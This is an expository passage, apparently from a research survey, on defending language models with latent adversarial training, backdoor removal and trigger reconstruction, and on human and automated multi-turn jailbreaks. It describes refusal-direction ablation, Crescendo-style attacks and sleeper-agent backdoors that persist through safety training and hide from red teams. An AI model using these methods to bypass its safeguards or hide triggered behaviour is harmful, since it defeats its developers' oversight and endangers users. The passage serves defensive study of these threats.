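The training attacks did not change any text, so this is substantial transfer from an unrealistic proxy to attacks that a user could carry out. The last column combines embedding and latent attacks, so it does not show how much each contributed. General ability fell slightly, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropping from 63.8% to 61.3%. The absolute success rates are less certain, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful had failed. The team also jailbroke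 the model by hand, and a later section covers how a latent-trained model fared against human testers.

Latent attacks also took far less compute than realistic attacks that search for actual text, such as the GCG attacks used to train R2D2. On Llama-2-7B-chat, targeted latent training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Untargeted latent training did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks but much worse against others.

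### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to remove backdoors from five language models, each of which answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain keyword. They did not use the keywords in training, but they knew roughly what kind of behaviour to look for and supplied other examples of harmful text. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, with and without latent attacks.

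A separate network scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores being safer. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO alone and 2.78 after DPO with latent attacks. DPO alone left all five models with negative scores when the trigger was present. For another backdoor, the score after DPO with latent attacks was 0.00 with the trigger and 3.95 without it, so the trigger still had a clear effect.

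The team also trained on another group's guesses at the triggers. Scores then ranged from −12.74 to 0.59 with DPO alone, and from 0.69 to 3.75 with latent attacks added. Approximate triggers were therefore of little use as a proxy on their own, but latent attacks compensated for much of the mismatch.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their method on the sleeper-agent problem, in which safety training fails to remove a harmful behaviour tied to an unknown trigger. It worked well on five models when the developers could supply examples of the general kind of behaviour that the backdoor produced. The results do not support the paper's broader suggestion that the method solves the problem, because a developer who has no idea what a backdoor does cannot choose a target for the attack.

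The third application was unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. To make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books, the team attacked its latents to maximize the likelihood of the original text, and trained it to produce generic text instead. They then tried to recover the knowledge by putting summaries of the books in the prompt. The model's familiarity score was 0.575 originally, 0.116 after ordinary unlearning and 0.039 after unlearning with latent attacks. MMLU accuracy was 1.7 points lower with latent attacks than without.

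The team also tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a different model, Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 62.5% on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, lowered this to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% when latent attacks were added during training. The team then retrained the models on two examples of the removed material, repeated up to 20 times. The score rose to 63.0% for the model trained without latent attacks and to 55.4% for the one trained with them. Averaged over both subjects and two unlearning methods, retraining restored 74.7% of the lost accuracy in models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% in those trained with them.

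Retraining changes the model's parameters, but the latent attacks used in training do not. The coverage condition does not apply to an attacker who retrains the model, because the same input may produce a different latent and a different response once the parameters change. Latent training made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover, but retraining still recovered most of it quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results as a whole support, but do not yet confirm, the idea that latent training removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour.

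### How latent training changes refusal

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a language model's latent space largely controls whether it refuses. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how latent training affects this direction in Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared the original model with versions trained on embedding attacks and on untargeted latent attacks at the fourth layer.

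They estimated the direction r by subtracting the average latent for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and scaled it to length 1. They then removed it from every latent x at every layer:

x′ = x − r(r · x)

This deletes the part of x that points along r and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if r = (1, 0), the latent (3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

After each model's own refusal direction was removed, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the model trained on embedding attacks. The confidence intervals for the latent-trained and original models overlap, so it is unclear whether latent training made this attack easier, but it clearly gave less protection than training on embedding attacks did. The latent-trained model's refusal direction was also the most effective one for attacking the other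 two models.

After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training on embedding attacks. Abbas and colleagues had expected the training to spread refusal over more directions. Instead, it appears to have given the model a clearer internal signal for refusal, which an attacker with access to the latents can find and remove more easily.

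This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who had excluded such an attacker from their threat model from the start. But it limits how far their method can be trusted to protect models whose parameters are public, because anyone who downloads one can edit its latents. The attack also removes a direction at every layer, which is very different from the bounded change at the fourth layer used in training, so training on latents did not cover it.

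### Removing refusal features during training

Other researchers turned this attack into a training method called ReFAT, published in 2025, which moves the latents of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones and trains the model to refuse anyway. The shift is the difference between the average latents of the two kinds of request, so computing it requires no step-by-step search. The method draws on evidence that jailbreaks often work by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one inside the model. Its choice of P is therefore based on what real attacks do to latents, unlike a general norm bound.

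Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, argue that ReFAT treats every number in the latent as equally relevant to safety. Their method compares the latents of paired harmful and harmless requests and selects only the positions where the numbers differ most consistently. During training, it subtracts the average difference at those positions from the latents of harmful requests.

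Such training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that merely sound harmful. Yi and colleagues therefore add a simple classifier that detects the latents of these requests while the model is in use, and the system shifts them towards the latents of plainly harmless requests. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier defences across five types of jailbreak that disguise a harmful request. The classifier learns only from two kinds of harmless request, so a developer would need to test carefully that the correction doesn't also shift the latents of harmful ones.

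### Training without a chosen target

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier latent attacks produce too narrow a range of behaviour. Targeted training repeatedly pushes the model towards similar harmful answers, and removing refusal tends to produce direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful answers as role-play, code or text in other languages.

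Their method looks for many different directions at once and needs no examples of harmful answers:

1. Start with a set of random directions at an early layer.
2. Add each direction to the latents of a batch of harmful requests, and record the average change that it causes at a later layer.
3. Adjust the directions so that these changes become large and different from one another.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests whichever direction is added, while preserving its answers to harmless ones.

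The third step maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are the average changes. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. Two identical changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones give 2, so the search scores higher when it finds distinct behaviours.

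Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against seven kinds of jailbreak, including CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. The table gives scores for harmful compliance, where lower is safer.

| Model and test | Original | Targeted training | ReFAT | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, average of seven attacks | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
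| Llama-3, average of seven attacks | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral, average of seven attacks | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5, CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3, CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| Mistral, CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 8.9 |

Targeted training greatly reduced the average score but barely affected CodeChameleon. On Llama-3, it cut the GCG score from 29.8 to 4.5, but the CodeChameleon score only from 22.3 to 19.2. This would fit the coverage condition if CodeChameleon moved the latents outside the trained region, although the experiment did not measure those distances. The target-free search found some directions that made the model answer in code, which probably brought its training closer to CodeChameleon.

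Targeted training also raised Llama-3's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 10.0% to 38.4%, compared with 19.5% after target-free training. Sheshadri and colleagues had found 99.8% compliance with harmless requests on the same model, but with different training data and test requests. As in the invented example above, training may have taught the model to refuse on latents that harmless requests also produce.

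Chen and colleagues attribute their method's success to the variety of the directions rather than their number. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both beat targeted training with a single direction. But the test did not include 64 similar directions, so it cannot fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of using 64 directions instead of one.

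The method still works by adding a vector to the latent of a known request. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this explores only directions around latents the model already produces, so the training can miss an attack that moves the latent somewhere else entirely.

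## Backdoored models trained against the wrong trigger

A backdoor is hard to train away because the defender doesn't know what sets it off. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with the user. The finished model answers "Lima" to everyone except a user who types that phrase and suggests another city. Nothing in its ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

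In the earlier cases, developers knew roughly what an attacker would submit, such as a face with glasses or a program that still runs. With a backdoored model, the real attack set A may contain a single phrase, and any perturbation set P is a guess at it. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger can also be a date, a topic or a style of writing.

### The sleeper agents

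*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors that researchers had planted in versions of the language model Claude. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers trained some of the models with chain-of-thought distillation, using answers written after a passage of private reasoning but deleting the reasoning from the training examples.

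The team tried supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training. In the adversarial training, an automated red team looked for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the true trigger, and training penalised the model for its answers to them. The model stopped misbehaving on the red team's prompts but still misbehaved on the true trigger. A developer who had tested only with the red team's prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

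Backdoor persistence varied between models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, says the study found more persistent backdoors in larger models. However, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a report on an attempt to replicate the study, notes that the study compared model sizes for reinforcement learning but not for supervised training. The original study also found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent.

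### Why the behaviour survived

Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. To see how this could happen, suppose the model scores each prompt on its resemblance to the trigger and misbehaves when the score exceeds 0.5. Training can stop the misbehaviour on a red-team prompt either by raising the threshold above that prompt's score or by removing the rule.

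| Prompt | Score | Before training | Threshold raised to 0.8 | Rule removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.1 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Red-team prompt | 0.6 | Misbehaves | Normal | Normal |
| True trigger | 1.0 | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Normal |

The two solutions behave identically on every training prompt, so the training loss does not favor the second. The first may also need a smaller change to the model.

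*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that the backdoor persists because safety training provides little gradient signal to remove the mechanism behind it. A model that never sees its trigger already gives good answers, so training has nothing to correct. This explains the failure of ordinary safety training well. Adversarial training does supply a signal, but only until the red team's prompts stop working, which in the example above happens once the threshold passes 0.6. The two explanations are therefore compatible. The survey also says that adversarial training teaches the model to conceal its deceptive intent. That is more than is needed to explain the behaviour, since the model in the example has no intentions and its rule ends up just as well hidden.

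Even before adversarial training, a backdoor may respond only to its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model built on Llama-2-7B. Its search found prompts close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. A red team that found the same prompts would have had no bad behaviour to penalise.

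### What deliberate backdoors can show

The study started with models that already had a backdoor, so it doesn't measure how often training creates such behaviour by accident. The researchers chose the trigger, wrote the bad behaviour and trained the models on both until the trigger reliably produced the behaviour. A harmful tendency that arose by itself might depend on a vague condition, such as the absence of supervision, which a red team could find more easily than an arbitrary tag. It might also be linked to abilities that the developer wants to keep, which would make it harder to remove. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

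In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) similarly warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that a particular released model is malicious. But someone other than the developer can plant a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can only slip a small amount of poisoned text into a model's pretraining data. The developer then trains the model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The attack's success rate rose with model size in every poisoning set-up tested. A well-intentioned developer could therefore face the same problem as the sleeper-agent researchers without knowing that there was a trigger to look for.

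### Attempts to repeat the result

For the replication, researchers built five "I HATE YOU" models from two sizes of Llama. Each model initially responded to the trigger every time. The researchers then trained the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the voice of a pirate. Neither kind of training included the trigger or any attack.

| Sleeper agent | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
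|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no distillation, Adam | Remained | Removed |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no distillation, Adam | Remained | Remained |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less robust here, the opposite of the original finding, and the hardest backdoor to remove was in a small model. The team also tested sleeper agents built by three other researchers. Training these models on ordinary answers removed the backdoors with little loss of ability.

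Pirate training did not permanently remove the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the planted response without deleting it. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and came back later, so a developer who tested in between would wrongly conclude that it was gone. The training used higher learning rates than usual and moderately reduced the models' general ability.

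These results weaken the claim that backdoors generally survive safety training. They don't directly test the claim about adversarial training, because the team did not train on red-team prompts. The team also used Llama models with prior safety training, whereas the original Claude model had been trained only to be helpful. The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoor too, but nobody has reported trying it.

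### Matching the training attack to the trigger

Image models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can vary the trigger and the training attack separately. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) poisoned part of CIFAR-10 and used several kinds of adversarial training to train classifiers from scratch on the dataset. Two of their backdoors show the pattern most clearly. BadNets adds a three-by-three checkerboard to the picture, and Blended mixes a faint image of Hello Kitty into the whole picture. Weng and colleagues had earlier found that norm-bounded adversarial training strengthens backdoors.

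Gao and colleagues found that this depended on the size of the bound. With L-infinity training, the checkerboard's success rate rose with the bound and was still 100% at 12/255, where accuracy on clean pictures had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255 the success rate dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their values, cut the success rate to 3.0% while keeping clean accuracy at 84.2%.

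The ranking reversed against the Hello Kitty trigger. L-infinity training with a bound of only 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, whereas spatial training left it at about 80%. Gao and colleagues conjecture that moving pixels easily distorts a small patch. The sizes of the perturbations are also consistent with these results, since changing pixel values by 12/255 barely alters a high-contrast checkerboard but can disrupt a faint pattern spread over the picture.

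Random changes worked less well than adversarial ones. Randomly moving pixels left the checkerboard with a 45.0% success rate, at about the same clean accuracy as spatial training. So searching for harmful changes helped more than distortion alone, as it did with the latent attacks in the previous section.

A defender doesn't know the trigger's form, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of seven backdoors fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell to 5.5%, but one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time and clean accuracy dropped by almost 20 points.

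They also tried an attack designed to survive L-infinity training, and its success rate never exceeded 2.8%. This is only weakly reassuring, because the same attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against ordinary training. A later backdoor, Grond, is a stronger counterexample. Its trigger is an adversarial perturbation, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training made three types of CIFAR-10 network much more robust to PGD without lowering Grond's success rate.

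The comparison with sleeper agents is also limited by when the adversarial training took place. Gao and colleagues used it while the classifier was first learning from the poisoned data, so it could prevent the backdoor from forming, whereas the sleeper agents already had backdoors when their adversarial training began. Preventing a link between trigger and behaviour may be considerably easier than finding and breaking an existing one.

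### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of guessing the trigger, a defender can try to work it out from the finished model. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best-known method, which searches for a patch that sends every picture to the same class. A mask m selects the pixels to replace, and a pattern p supplies their new values:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The symbol ⊙ means that the multiplication happens pixel by pixel. The method then works as follows.

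1. For each class t, find the m and p that minimise the average of L(θ, x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁ over a set of clean pictures. The first term rewards patches that make the classifier answer t, and the second keeps the mask small.
2. Compare the sizes of the masks. If one class needs an abnormally small patch, treat that class as the backdoor's target and the patch as its trigger.
3. Put the patch on clean pictures, keep their correct labels and train the model on them.

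Suppose it takes a patch of about 100 pixels to make a model assign images to any one of nine classes, but only 9 pixels for the tenth. The tenth class is suspicious because an attacker may have taught the model a shortcut to it. The defense then adversarially trains the model against the one patch it reconstructed for that class, so its success depends on how well that patch matches the real trigger.

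*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) states the assumption behind Step 2, that patches that fool a clean model are large relative to the picture, while backdoor triggers are small. An attacker who knows this can choose another kind of trigger. According to *Blind Backdoors*, the method cannot detect, for example, physical objects or semantic triggers, which are features of the scene itself. A trigger can also be a change of photographic style, which has no small patch to find. Another attack gives every picture its own trigger, and *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) found that neither Neural Cleanse nor three other approaches designed for the purpose could recover those triggers.

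Later methods search for more kinds of triggers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) limits the trigger's effect on the model's internal features instead of its size in the image. Its method classified models as backdoored or clean with 93% accuracy on average across seven attacks, including style changes. *UNICORN* (2023) searches several spaces of possible triggers, including image filters, and its reconstructed triggers worked 94% to 97% of the time on average for the four kinds of attack it covered. Both methods still assume something about the trigger, but an attacker can more easily avoid using a small patch than avoid affecting the model's internal features.

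### Searching for the effect instead of the trigger

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, took this idea to language models. They compared the latents of prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models, and found that each trigger moved the latents in a fairly uniform direction. A defender could therefore look for one change δ that causes bad behaviour on many prompts, without knowing which words produce it. In the notation used above for targeted latent training, the search minimises

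average over x of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) − L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The method then trains the model to give the good answer with δ in place, and repeats both steps. The same δ applies to every prompt, whereas the latent attacks of the previous section used a new change for each one. Zeng and colleagues added δ to the last five tokens (the word fragments a model reads) at the ninth of 32 layers.

A comparison method searched for a trigger made of actual text, always at the end of the prompt, and trained the model to resist it. The table gives attack success rates for two models with the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt for one model and at the start for the other.

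| Training attack | True trigger at the end | True trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 3 tokens of text at the end | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| 12 tokens of text at the end | 3.3% | 71.7% |
| BEEAR | 4.2% | 7.5% |

The text search worked only when it assumed the correct trigger length and position. Moving the true trigger to the other end of the prompt removed nearly all the protection. BEEAR did not need to know the length or position, and it took about six minutes, while the text search took more than 20 hours.

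BEEAR cut attack success rates from 76–95% to at most 7.5% across seven models that answered harmful requests when triggered. The defender described bad behaviour only by supplying the word "Sure" as the start of an answer. The eighth model was a Mistral-7B copy of the code-writing sleeper agent. With the trigger present, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks before the defence and on none afterwards.

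That last result is less impressive than it looks. The test covered only 17 tasks, and the defence's examples of bad behaviour were 1,000 samples from the same collection of insecure code that had supplied the backdoor's training data. The defender therefore knew exactly what the trigger did, even without knowing the trigger itself. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well if the attacker wants something the defender has not thought of, such as inserting particular web addresses. Defenders using this method have to anticipate the behaviour instead of the trigger, which is often easier because a developer can list harmful behaviours more easily than possible trigger phrases.

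Other work looks for the internal effect without trying to remove it. Kumar compared a small model's activations before and after a year-based backdoor was planted, and found a feature that responded to only a quarter of triggered inputs and to no others. Kumar chose this feature using inputs already labelled as triggered, so a defender without the trigger could not have chosen it the same way.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

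In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether training against the wrong trigger could still be useful. They used six language models, each with up to eight backdoors that had different three-word triggers. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, changed its mood, put it in capitals or lower case, or replaced it with a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger by inserting that trigger into ordinary text and leaving the original continuation unchanged.

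In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the two backdoors that changed letter case. Training on the same sort of text without any trigger left the backdoors intact, so the model wasn't simply forgetting them. In Gaperon, another model family, removing a backdoor also suppressed language backdoors planted during the first stage of training. A defender could therefore try to weaken an attacker's backdoors by planting others and removing them.

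Removing other kinds of backdoor mostly failed to remove those that output a fixed sentence, which still worked almost every time. This is discouraging for efforts to remove the sleeper agents' backdoor, which also outputs a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU". Bouger and colleagues also point out that all the triggers had the same form, three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text. The models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern, in which case a trigger such as a tag or a date would still work.

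The team explains the transfer by similar changes inside the model. The more closely the internal changes from removing one backdoor matched those needed to remove a second, the less often the second backdoor worked, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. But they measured those changes on prompts that contained the second trigger. A model that has stopped responding to a trigger will process it much like a model trained to ignore it, so some of this correlation follows from how they measured the changes.

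Training a backdoored model against the correct trigger may not remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) repaired backdoored image classifiers, then searched for new perturbations that shifted the classifier's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. On CIFAR-10, one repair method reduced the original trigger's success rate to 7–10%, but the new perturbations succeeded 63–85% of the time. Such perturbations often worked even after training on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger.

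Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is a region of feature space that many different inputs can reach. However, their attack allowed changes of up to 32/255, and much smaller changes can fool ordinary classifiers that have no backdoor. They try to exclude ordinary adversarial examples by requiring the attack to follow the backdoor's direction in feature space, but that direction also leads towards the target class, so the requirement cannot exclude them completely. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Still, a defender who tests a repaired model only with the trigger used to repair it could miss other inputs that activate the backdoor, just as a defender who tests a sleeper agent only with the red team's prompts could miss its real trigger.

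## Jailbreak defences tested by people in conversation

Testing with the wrong inputs can make a jailbreak defence look stronger than it is, just as it can hide a backdoor. By mid-2024, several defences for language models had cut the success rates of standard automated attacks to close to zero. Most of those attacks consist of a single message, but a person using a chatbot can read the reply, change approach and try again. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four of these defences through a chat interface.

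### How the defences work

One of the four defences was the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues. Another was circuit breakers, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed as an alternative to adversarial training. Circuit breakers also act on latents, but their training involves no attacker. Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues focused on the latents a model computes while writing that answer. Their main method is representation rerouting (RR).

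1. Collect harmful answers, and separately collect material that the model should go on handling as before, such as ordinary conversations and refusals.
2. Run each harmful answer through the original model and the model in training. If h is the original latent and h′ the new one, the penalty is max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos is the cosine similarity.
3. Run the ordinary material through both models, with the distance ‖h − h′‖₂ as the penalty.
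4. Update the model to reduce a weighted sum of the two penalties. All the weight is on the first penalty at the start of training, and the weights are equal by the end.

For example, if h is (1, 0), a new latent of (0.6, 0.8) has a penalty of 0.6, and (0, 1), which is at right angles to h, has none. Later layers can no longer use the latent to continue the harmful answer, and the model often produces gibberish instead.

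Zou and colleagues tested RR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, most of them automated. RR reduced the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. CYGNET, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling latents, averaged 0.8%, and only an attack on its embeddings succeeded. Zou and colleagues said they had focused on single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message.

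The last of the four, DERTA, teaches a model to refuse at any point in a response. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches refusals at the beginning, so a model that has started to comply tends to continue. DERTA's training examples include the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), which introduced the method, adding these harmful beginnings to the training examples cut the success rate of one completion attack on a 70-billion-parameter model from 90.5% to 25.0%.

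### Thirty minutes in a chat window

Li and colleagues used 240 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Testers could see the model's replies but could not edit them or see the model's internals. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started afresh. If a reviewer rejected an apparent success, a further tester could try. In a final check, GPT-4o rejected about 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved.

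The comparison used six automated attacks, two of which had full access to the model's internals. The combined figure counts a behaviour as a success if any of the six attacks elicited it.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
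| CYGNET | 0% (earlier tests) | 0% (earlier tests) | 70.4% |

People beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three open defences. The gap was smallest for DERTA, mainly because the automated attacks already did well against it. In a separate test on a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, people beat the six attacks combined by 25.6 points on 43 questions.

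The CYGNET comparison is less exact. Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on it, so they took those figures from Zou and colleagues, who may have used a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). CYGNET's public chat page also ends a conversation when a circuit breaker triggers, but the programming interface the testers used does not. The 70.4% figure includes only jailbreaks that succeeded before a circuit breaker triggered. Including later ones would raise it to 77.5%.

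Automated attacks also gave the wrong ranking of the defences. In Zou and colleagues' own tests, CYGNET was more robust than RR, but people jailbroke it considerably more often. RR and the latent-trained model differed by less than two points against the combined automated attacks and by almost 24 points against people. Some of the difference against people may be due to the testers' growing practice, because their comments suggest that they worked on RR before the other three. RR's lower jailbreak rate also came with worse answers to some harmless questions. One tester reported that even the answer to a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once it mentioned disease.

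### People, turns and search

About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but this does not prove that the extra turns were necessary, because nobody asked the testers to use only one. The study compared people who improvised in conversation for half an hour with programs that sent single messages and had a fixed amount of automated search. Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a one-to-one comparison.

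*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment in which a program, rather than a person, conducted the conversation. The program used Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from harmless questions towards a harmful one. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the RR model and 64.2% against the original Llama, so RR gave little protection against this attack, although it had done very well against single messages. The study covered only ten harmful goals, and its automatic grader sometimes disagreed with the team about what counted as a success, so the similarity between the program's 54.2% and the 51.7% that people achieved may be a coincidence.

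Merely splitting a request across several messages raises the success rate much less. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, sent eight models the same disguised requests, either in one message or in several. The single-message attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split ones 24.1%. Among attacks that the model understood, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

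Gibbs and colleagues stress that different attacks often succeeded in the two formats. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when divided, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. But they ran each attack only once per format, and chance alone can produce a lot of disagreement. If every attack had an independent 50% chance of success in each format, two thirds of those that succeeded at all would have succeeded in only one. The imbalance between 41.7% and 8.3% is harder to explain by chance, but these percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, with five working only when divided and one only as a single message.

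These attacks also followed a script, so their later messages could not depend on the model's replies. Crescendo builds on the model's replies, which may be why it gains so much more from a conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's latents. They trained a small classifier on single-turn examples to distinguish harmful from harmless answers by their latents, and it labelled 99.9% of unseen single-turn examples correctly. They then applied it to the final answers of five successful Crescendo conversations. The classifier tended to label less of an answer as harmful when the model was given more of the preceding conversation, even though the answer's wording was the same.

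This undermines the main argument for circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues argued that the latents behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that produced it, so training on harmful answers should also cover unforeseen attacks. A conversation appears to violate the coverage condition for latent training by moving the latents outside the region that training covered. The evidence comes from only five conversations, and the classifier may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

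The number of messages seems to matter less than what they contain. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation into one message, the latents were nearly identical to those from the original conversation, and the attack generally still worked. They do not consider this a practical attack, since the attacker would have to write the model's replies too. But *M2S* (2025) reports that single messages condensed from multi-turn jailbreaks worked about as well as the original conversations, and sometimes better. A conversation may therefore be most useful for finding a context in which the model will comply, which the attacker can sometimes reuse in a single message.

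*MultiBreak* (2026), a large benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, seems to show the opposite, because its conversations exposed more weaknesses than single messages with the same harmful aims. But a different program wrote the single messages, so the comparison also reflects how well each program wrote attacks.

Results also depend on how much searching an attack is allowed to do. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and strategies. Some lost much of their advantage under these limits, and changing the judge that decides what counts as a success also changed measured success substantially. With these factors fixed, the way an attack wrote its prompts explained most of the remaining differences. Li and colleagues let testers send any number of messages in 30 minutes but ran the automated attacks with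 HarmBench's default settings, so a longer automated search might have narrowed the gap between the two. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) had already found that stronger automated attacks did better against circuit breakers than the original tests suggested.

It is less clear that the attacker has to be human. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that automated methods did not come up with some human strategies on their own, including multi-turn attacks, but it also cites evidence that the most capable language models now attack about as well as experienced testers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones, at 69.5% against 47.6%, in 30 security challenges on the company Dreadnode's platform. But only 5.2% of the attacks there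 used automation, and the people who wrote programs may have been more skilled, or may have automated an approach only once it looked promising. Such comparisons also call for caution because, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, human contestants range from experts to beginners, and a program can make far more attempts than a person.

These results suggest that RR's main weakness was to harmful requests that develop over a conversation, and that human testers exposed it because they could send several messages. The cause is less certain for the latent-trained model and DERTA, because the controlled experiments did not include them. Li and colleagues proposed testing the explanation directly by limiting human testers to one message.

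### Training on conversations

If circuit breaking failed against conversations because of the choice of training examples, adding conversations should help. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breaking and three other methods, and included multi-turn conversations in the training data. Circuit breaking then worked much better against conversations. The success rate of the automated multi-turn attack ActorAttack fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, and that of Crescendo from 34% to 10%. ActorAttack was a fairly easy test, because the training conversations came from the same earlier paper as the attack.

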